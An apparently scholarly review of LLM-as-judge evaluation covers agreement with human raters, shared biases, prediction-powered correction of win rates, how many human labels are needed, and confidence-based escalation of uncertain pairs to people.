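Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). A majority vote over three prompting techniques passed in 41%, slightly more often than any of the three alone. When the team counted only each model's best technique on each dataset, the figure rose to 47%. That figure is probably too high, because the team used the same labels to choose the technique and to decide whether the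 model passed.

In one of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, people labeled photographs whose correct category was already known. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is less informative about preferences. On most datasets where people compared AI outputs, human alpha was below 0.2. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, because there was so little agreement for it to reduce. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

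A judge can also pass by agreeing with the larger of two groups of people. When the groups have different standards, the team recommends testing the judge against each group separately.

### How consistent are expert verdicts?

Even a single expert's comparisons can be widely inconsistent. In a 2022 exercise, six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing 15 research documents in pairs, stating how many times as valuable one was as the other. One of them rated document M as twice as valuable as L, L as 100 times as valuable as K, and K as twice as valuable as J. Those ratings imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but the same researcher put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. For another pair of documents, one chain of comparisons implied a ratio of 10 and another implied a ratio of 50,000.

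The researchers also differed from each other. For one, the most valuable document was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while for another the ratio was in the trillions. Their rankings of the documents were much more alike, which is somewhat reassuring for pairwise judging because it needs only the direction of each preference, not its size.

Participants disagreed partly because some of them weren't sure what "value" meant in the question. A clearer criterion would help, and having raters discuss their largest disagreements and then vote again might help too. But verdicts given after discussion are no longer independent, so a study that does this should also keep the original verdicts for measuring agreement.

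Expert reviews of research papers show similar noise. The Unjournal pays experts, usually two per paper, to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave models the same papers and rating guidelines as the experts. Each rating was a percentile from 0 to 100 for a single paper, not a pairwise verdict. In the first version of the study, which covered 57 papers, they concluded that GPT-5 Pro, the best of six models, agreed with the experts at least as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The table shows the overall ratings from a later version, in which 45 papers had ratings from both the experts and GPT-5 Pro.

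| Measure | One expert with another | GPT-5 Pro with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Average difference in points | 11.0 | 10.3 |

The first row favors the model because an average of several experts is less noisy than one expert. If the experts correlate with each other at *r* and the average contains *k* of them, one can estimate the model's correlation with a single expert by multiplying the observed correlation by

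$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

With about 1.9 experts per paper, this lowers 0.52 to 0.44, almost the same as the 0.43 between experts. Both figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.43 runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

In the second row, by contrast, the model's ordinary correlation is well below that of the experts. GPT-5 Pro's ratings differed most from the experts' on papers with extreme ratings, which may explain the difference. For pairwise judging, the rank correlation is more relevant because it depends only on the order of the papers. On that measure, GPT-5 Pro looks about as good as another expert, though the experts agreed only modestly with one another.

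On some criteria, the experts agree too little for their ratings to serve as a reference. Their ratings for open science, which covers practices such as sharing data, had a rank correlation of −0.03 with each other. No judge could reliably agree with ratings like these, so low agreement wouldn't count against a judge.

### When people share the judge's bias

More raters can reduce this noise, but they can't remove a bias that most people have. Suppose the first answer in a pair is longer, the true quality gap is *q* in log-odds, and people lean toward longer answers by *h* and the judge by *b*. The human majority then follows the sign of *q* + *h*, and the judge usually follows the sign of *q* + *b*. If *h* and *b* are equal, the judge's usual verdict always matches the majority, however large the bias is, so the test can detect only the difference between *b* and *h*.

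A better judge can score lower when it is tested against human labels. Suppose a bias in the labels reverses the majority verdict on 20 of 100 pairs. A judge with the same bias would agree with the majority on all 100, while a judge that always picked the better answer would agree on only 80. A team that chose its judge or wording by human agreement would choose the biased one. This is a practical risk because some human data favors longer answers and answers that agree with the user.

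Omar and colleagues describe bias shared by judges and people as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. When they simulated a shared bias, judges worse than the simulated people still passed less than 5% of the time. But "worse" in their simulations means noisier, so a judge that is less noisy than people and equally biased counts as better. The result therefore doesn't show that the test can detect a shared bias.

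Expert raters can help when the bias comes from raters being unable to check the content. A layperson may prefer a confident proof that contains an error, while a mathematician will usually notice the error. For this reason, ProactBench cautions that crowdworkers' ratings aren't expert ratings. Experts can still share the habits of their field, such as a preference for familiar methods or a particular style of writing. Where a correct answer exists, it is a better reference than expert ratings. Llama 3.3 70B did well when scored against people's preferences on MT-Bench but poorly when scored against JudgeBench's correctness labels.

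Because the answers in a matched pair differ only in a chosen feature, such as padding, praise or position, researchers know what an unbiased judge should do without relying on people's general taste. Human verdicts on the same pairs show whether people have the bias too, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment with flattering answers. But matched pairs can reveal only the biases that someone thought to test.

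Later outcomes can provide a reference that neither the judge nor the raters control. The Unjournal's experts and the models both predicted what tier of journal would publish each paper, so researchers can compare the predictions with where the papers appear. Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that publication isn't the same as quality, and journal referees may share some of the experts' preferences. A model may also have read about a paper's success during training, so the best test uses papers that appeared after its training ended. Such outcomes can take years, and the judge may be out of use by then.

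## How many human comparisons are needed, and can they correct the judge?

With about 300 human comparisons, a team can correct a judge's estimate of how often one system beats another and know the result to within about five percentage points. Without the judge, that precision takes about 380 comparisons, so a typical judge saves about a quarter of the human work. The same comparisons don't show which of the judge's individual verdicts are wrong, and fixing those takes far more human comparisons.

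### Correcting a win rate

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap verdicts with a few human ones. The judge first compares a large set of pairs. People and the judge then both compare a smaller set, and the team adds the average difference between them to the judge's result on the large set. Let *H* be 1 if people prefer the system under evaluation and 0 if they prefer its opponent, and let *J* be the judge's verdict coded the same way. With *N* pairs that only the judge has compared and *n* pairs with both kinds of verdict, the estimate that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* is

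$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(H_k - J_k)$$

Suppose a judge gives a new chatbot a win rate of 62% on 5,000 pairs. On 300 other pairs, people give it 55% and the judge gives it 61%. The judge and the people disagree on a quarter of those 300 pairs. The corrected win rate is 62 + (55 − 61) = 56%.

The correction removes the judge's bias, but the judge's individual mistakes add noise. The squared standard error is

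$$\frac{\text{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(H-J)}{n} = \frac{0.236}{5000} + \frac{0.246}{300}$$

which gives a standard error of 0.029. The 300 human labels alone also have a standard error of 0.029, so the 5,000 extra verdicts haven't made the estimate any more precise. When the win rate is near 50%, this plain correction helps only if the judge agrees with people on more than about 75% of pairs.

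A weighted version uses the judge's verdicts only as far as they track people's choices. Writing averages with a bar, it estimates the win rate as

$$\bar{H}_n + \lambda(\bar{J}_N - \bar{J}_n), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(H,J)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(J)}$$

The difference in brackets shows whether the labeled pairs were unusual. Here the judge's win rate is one point lower on the labeled pairs than on the large set, so the human figure of 55% is probably slightly low too. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. In the example the best λ is 0.47, which raises the estimate by about half a point.

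| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 pairs | 62.0% | 0.007 | 60.7–63.3% |
| People alone, 300 pairs | 55.0% | 0.029 | 49.4–60.6% |
| Plain correction | 56.0% | 0.029 | 50.2–61.8% |
| Weighted correction | 55.5% | 0.025 | 50.5–60.4% |

Matching the weighted version with human labels alone would take about 390 labels. Of the three intervals that use human labels, two exclude 50% and one includes it, so the team should choose its method before seeing the results.

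Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centered on a biased estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares translation systems using GEMBA, an LLM-based metric that scores one translation at a time. The 95% intervals from GEMBA alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals with the same metric contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

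*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. The simplest way to use these rates is to solve for the win rate that would produce the judge's 62%. In the example, the judge picks the chatbot in 83% of the pairs where people do and in 34% of the pairs where they don't, which gives (62 − 34)/(83 − 34) = 57%. But dividing by the difference between the rates magnifies the noise, so the standard error is about 0.053, nearly twice that of the human labels alone. The paper fits a statistical model under constraints rather than using this formula.

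### From agreement to the number of labels

If the judge has compared far more pairs than people have, it saves a share of about ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between *H* and *J*. When people and the judge each choose the system in about half of the pairs, ρ equals Cohen's kappa and is twice the agreement rate, minus 1. The table uses these formulas to estimate how many human comparisons are needed to measure a win rate near 50% with three different margins of error.

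| Agreement with people | Labels saved | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0% | 380 | 1,070 | 2,400 |
| 70% | 16% | 320 | 900 | 2,020 |
| 75% | 25% | 290 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 80% | 36% | 250 | 680 | 1,540 |
| 85% | 49% | 200 | 540 | 1,220 |
| 90% | 64% | 140 | 380 | 860 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many human labels, with or without a judge. At the agreement rates in Messing's test on Chatbot Arena, one judge with one wording would save about 13% of the labels, and averaging over three judges and five wordings would save about 15%. Both figures are low partly because each match had only one human vote.

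The figures in the table are minimums. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard significance test for the weighted version too often reported differences that didn't exist when there were few labels. They offer a more reliable permutation test, though it detects real differences less often. They also warn that using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error can make that margin too small.

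Ranking many systems takes more labels than comparing two. Arena's mathematics leaderboard had so few human votes in October 2026 that the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

*DIAL* derives a rule for when judges help with such a ranking. With *K* systems, human labels alone have to determine *K* − 1 differences in strength. If people's preferences follow the judges' shared ranking, the labels only have to determine a smaller number *d* of adjustments to it. Let Δ be the extra prediction error (log loss per comparison) that comes from forcing human preferences into the judges' pattern. Relying on the judges then gives a better estimate when roughly

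$$n\Delta < \frac{K-1-d}{2}$$

For 20 chatbots, one adjustment and a Δ of 0.01, the judges help until there are about 900 human comparisons. Beyond that, their bias adds more error than they remove by reducing noise. DIAL doesn't require Δ in advance, because it sets the weight on the judges by testing how well different weights predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

### Why the savings rarely exceed half

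Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most double the value of each human label, so it saves no more than half of them. This holds however many pairs the judge compares. The theorem has four conditions:

- Each score is yes or no, such as a win or a loss.
- People label a random sample of the items.
- The method gives an unbiased estimate and uses only the scores, without modeling how they depend on the content of the prompts.
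- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

The last condition is how they define "no more capable". For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and the judge marks each answer right or wrong. The model gets 90 right, and the judge marks 10 incorrectly, so the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones. Its squared correlation with the truth is then 0.44, so it saves at most 44% of the labels. If it instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, it saves at most 20%.

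In pairwise judging, the model's score is its win rate. The chatbot in the earlier example wins 55% of its comparisons and the judge agrees with people on 75%, so the last condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. But a more general result in the same paper does. Under the first three conditions, no method can multiply the value of the labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which is about 1.3 in the example. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 300 labels would be worth no more than about 396. For close comparisons like this, a judge needs to agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs to save over half of the labels.

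On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the limit on the savings factor calculated from the data was close to two for some of the six evaluated models but below two for all of them. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the limit exceeded two only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers raised the savings somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the savings factor was slightly above two for a weaker Llama model and below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

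Dorner and colleagues also show that the limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. Larger savings are therefore possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialized judge.

A judge can agree with people on most pairs without reducing the number of human labels needed. If people prefer a strong model in 95% of pairs, and the judge picks that model in a random 95% of pairs, they agree on 90.5% of pairs. The judge's average is exactly right, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with people's, so they save no labels. The team still needs the labels because it doesn't know in advance that the judge's average is right.

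### When the labeled pairs aren't a random sample

The correction assumes that the labeled pairs are a random sample from the same population as the pairs in the final average. The labels also have to come from the right people, because the choice of raters can change the corrected result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowdworkers'.

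Labeling mostly close pairs can make the correction wrong, though teams are often tempted to do it because those pairs are the most interesting. Suppose half of all pairs are close, and the judge overstates the win rate by 10 points on those and by 2 points on the rest. Its average bias across all pairs is 6 points. If nine in ten labeled pairs are close, the measured bias is 9.2 points, so the correction subtracts 3.2 points too many.

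The solution is to record each pair's probability of being chosen for labeling and weight its label by the inverse of that probability. If a close pair was nine times as likely to be chosen as a clear one, each label on a clear pair counts nine times as much as one on a close pair. Sargent and colleagues built this weighting into a method for ranking models. They tested it on ten models with 10,000 simulated human votes per trial and verdicts from an average of ten judges. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so for the least reliable of the 45 differences between models.

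| How the platform chose which models to compare | Ordinary prediction-powered inference | With inverse weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 0% | 88% |
| Mostly between models with similar scores | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 86% | 87% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 17% | 88% |

The ordinary method did well under the 2024 rule because it compared the pairs of models almost equally often. Adding the judges' verdicts reduced the squared error by 30–36% compared with using human votes alone with the same inverse weights. These gains may be smaller with real people, because the "human" votes came from a reward model, whose preferences are probably more consistent than those of many visitors.

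A platform with a good judge still needs to collect human votes. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of people comparing two particular models falls toward zero, the estimated win rate between those models loses its usual precision, because human preferences are too noisy for any judge to predict perfectly.

### Choosing which pairs people should label

A team can label more of the pairs where the judge is least reliable, provided it weights the labels suitably. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends this for the types of evaluation where the judge predicts human ratings poorly, and gives a way to plan the number of human ratings in advance.

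Labeling more of the close pairs often brings only a modest gain. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 40% of close pairs and 10% of clear ones, half the pairs are of each kind, and the mistakes go equally in both directions. The most efficient plan is to label each kind in proportion to the square root of its disagreement rate, which means two close pairs for every clear one. With 300 labels and the plain correction, this reduces the variance by 10% compared with labeling both kinds equally, about as much as 33 extra labels would.

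The gain can be larger when the team has a narrower question. In one of Sargent and colleagues' experiments, the goal was to find the best of ten models. Human votes on randomly chosen pairs of models identified it in 38% of trials. Concentrating the votes on models that could still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judges' verdicts raised it to 74%.

Choosing which items people label can also make testing the judge more efficient. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing these items. The best estimated a measure of agreement between the judge and people up to 41% more precisely than random selection did.

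Disagreement among judges is a practical guide to which pairs need human labels, since the most disputed classifications in Messing's propaganda test were most often wrong. But every pair needs some chance of selection, because judges can also be wrong when they all agree.

### Correcting a single verdict

Knowing that the judge overstates a win rate by six points doesn't show which verdicts to change. In the chatbot example, people agree with the judge about 75% of the time, whether it picks the chatbot or the opponent. Without more information about a pair, the judge's verdict is still the best guess, so the human labels correct the average without changing any verdict.

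Correcting a verdict requires information that distinguishes one pair from another, such as how the judge's repeated votes split. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a small labeled set to learn how to turn counts of wins, losses and ties into a verdict. This helps because judges use ties inconsistently. On one set of translations, 12% to 38% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's votes were ties, depending on which of three similar prompts it received.

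Picking the wrong side counted as an error of 2, and confusing a tie with a win counted as 1. With 12 votes per pair, replacing a majority vote with the calibrated rule lowered the average error from 0.65 to 0.59 on English–German translations and from 0.53 to 0.50 on Chinese–English ones. The votes already included both orders of the answers, so this improvement was in addition to any gain from swapping the order.

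Features of the answers can also help correct a judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* models the gap between human and LLM judgments using such features, and improved agreement with people for six judges on two benchmarks. Human labels are important because a judge's verdicts alone can't separate quality from bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recommends using a few trusted labels to test each combination of judge, feature and task. Among its 15 judges, the cheap models strongly preferred longer answers and the frontier models didn't, so a length correction estimated on one judge could make another worse.

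### Passing uncertain pairs to people

A team can instead accept only the verdicts in which the judge is confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a rule that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the pairs the judge decides. The rule needs a confidence score for each verdict and a few hundred pairs with human labels, usually 500 in the paper's experiments.

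The procedure starts with a very high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts how often people disagree with the verdicts above the threshold, then calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate that allows for the sample size. It stops when the bound exceeds the permitted rate. Suppose the permitted rate is 15% and the bound has 90% confidence. If people disagree with 36 of 300 verdicts above the threshold (12%), the bound is about 14.8% and the threshold passes. If they disagree with 40 (13.3%), the bound is about 16.2% and the threshold fails.

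The rule guarantees that, for at least 90% of possible sets of labeled pairs, the judge will agree with people on at least 85% of the new pairs it decides. The 85% is an average over those pairs, so agreement may be less likely on some of them. The guarantee assumes that the new pairs come from the same population as the labeled ones, but the rule still worked when Jung and colleagues calibrated it on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another.

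When a model is not confident enough about a pair, the pair goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict, and a team can send it to people. On Chatbot Arena data, with a target of 85% agreement, a sequence of three models (Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) decided 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. When GPT-4 had to decide every pair, it never met the target.

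The team can't simply accept the judge's stated confidence. When Jung and colleagues trusted every GPT-4 verdict with a reported probability of at least 85%, they accepted 95% of the verdicts and met the target in only 0.1% of trials. On another dataset, GPT-4's confidence differed from its agreement with people by an average of 22 points. GPT-4 is an older model, but *SCOPE*, which also lets users set an error rate for pairwise judging, reports that judges are often highly confident when they are wrong.

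The rule still works when a judge is merely overconfident, because human labels set the threshold. If the judge reports 99% confidence when it should report 85%, the threshold moves up. A bigger problem is a judge that is as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its correct ones, because no threshold can then separate them and people have to decide most of the pairs. On one dataset, Mistral 7B's probabilities were slightly worse than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* uses a separately trained confidence estimator because higher confidence doesn't always mean less disagreement with people.

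Jung and colleagues improved the judge's confidence scores by prompting it five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaging the probabilities. This reduced GPT-4's average gap from 22 points to about 10. The method resembles opinion fuzzing with personas based on real choices. However, examples with random labels also reduced the gap to 11 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on imitating real annotators.

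Escalation takes many more human labels than correcting an average. At the Chatbot Arena rate, people would have to decide about 1,840 of 5,000 pairs, in addition to the 500 used to set the threshold. Estimating the win rate to within five points took only 300 labels. Escalation also leaves mistakes in the pairs that the judge decides. If people disagree with 15% of those verdicts and all the mistakes favor the same system, that system's win rate is about 9 points too high. A team that needs both reliable verdicts and a reliable average should therefore also have people label a random sample of the pairs that the judge decides.

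The pairs sent to people may need several labels each. In Jung and colleagues' data, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on the pairs the models left undecided, compared with 90% on the pairs the models decided.
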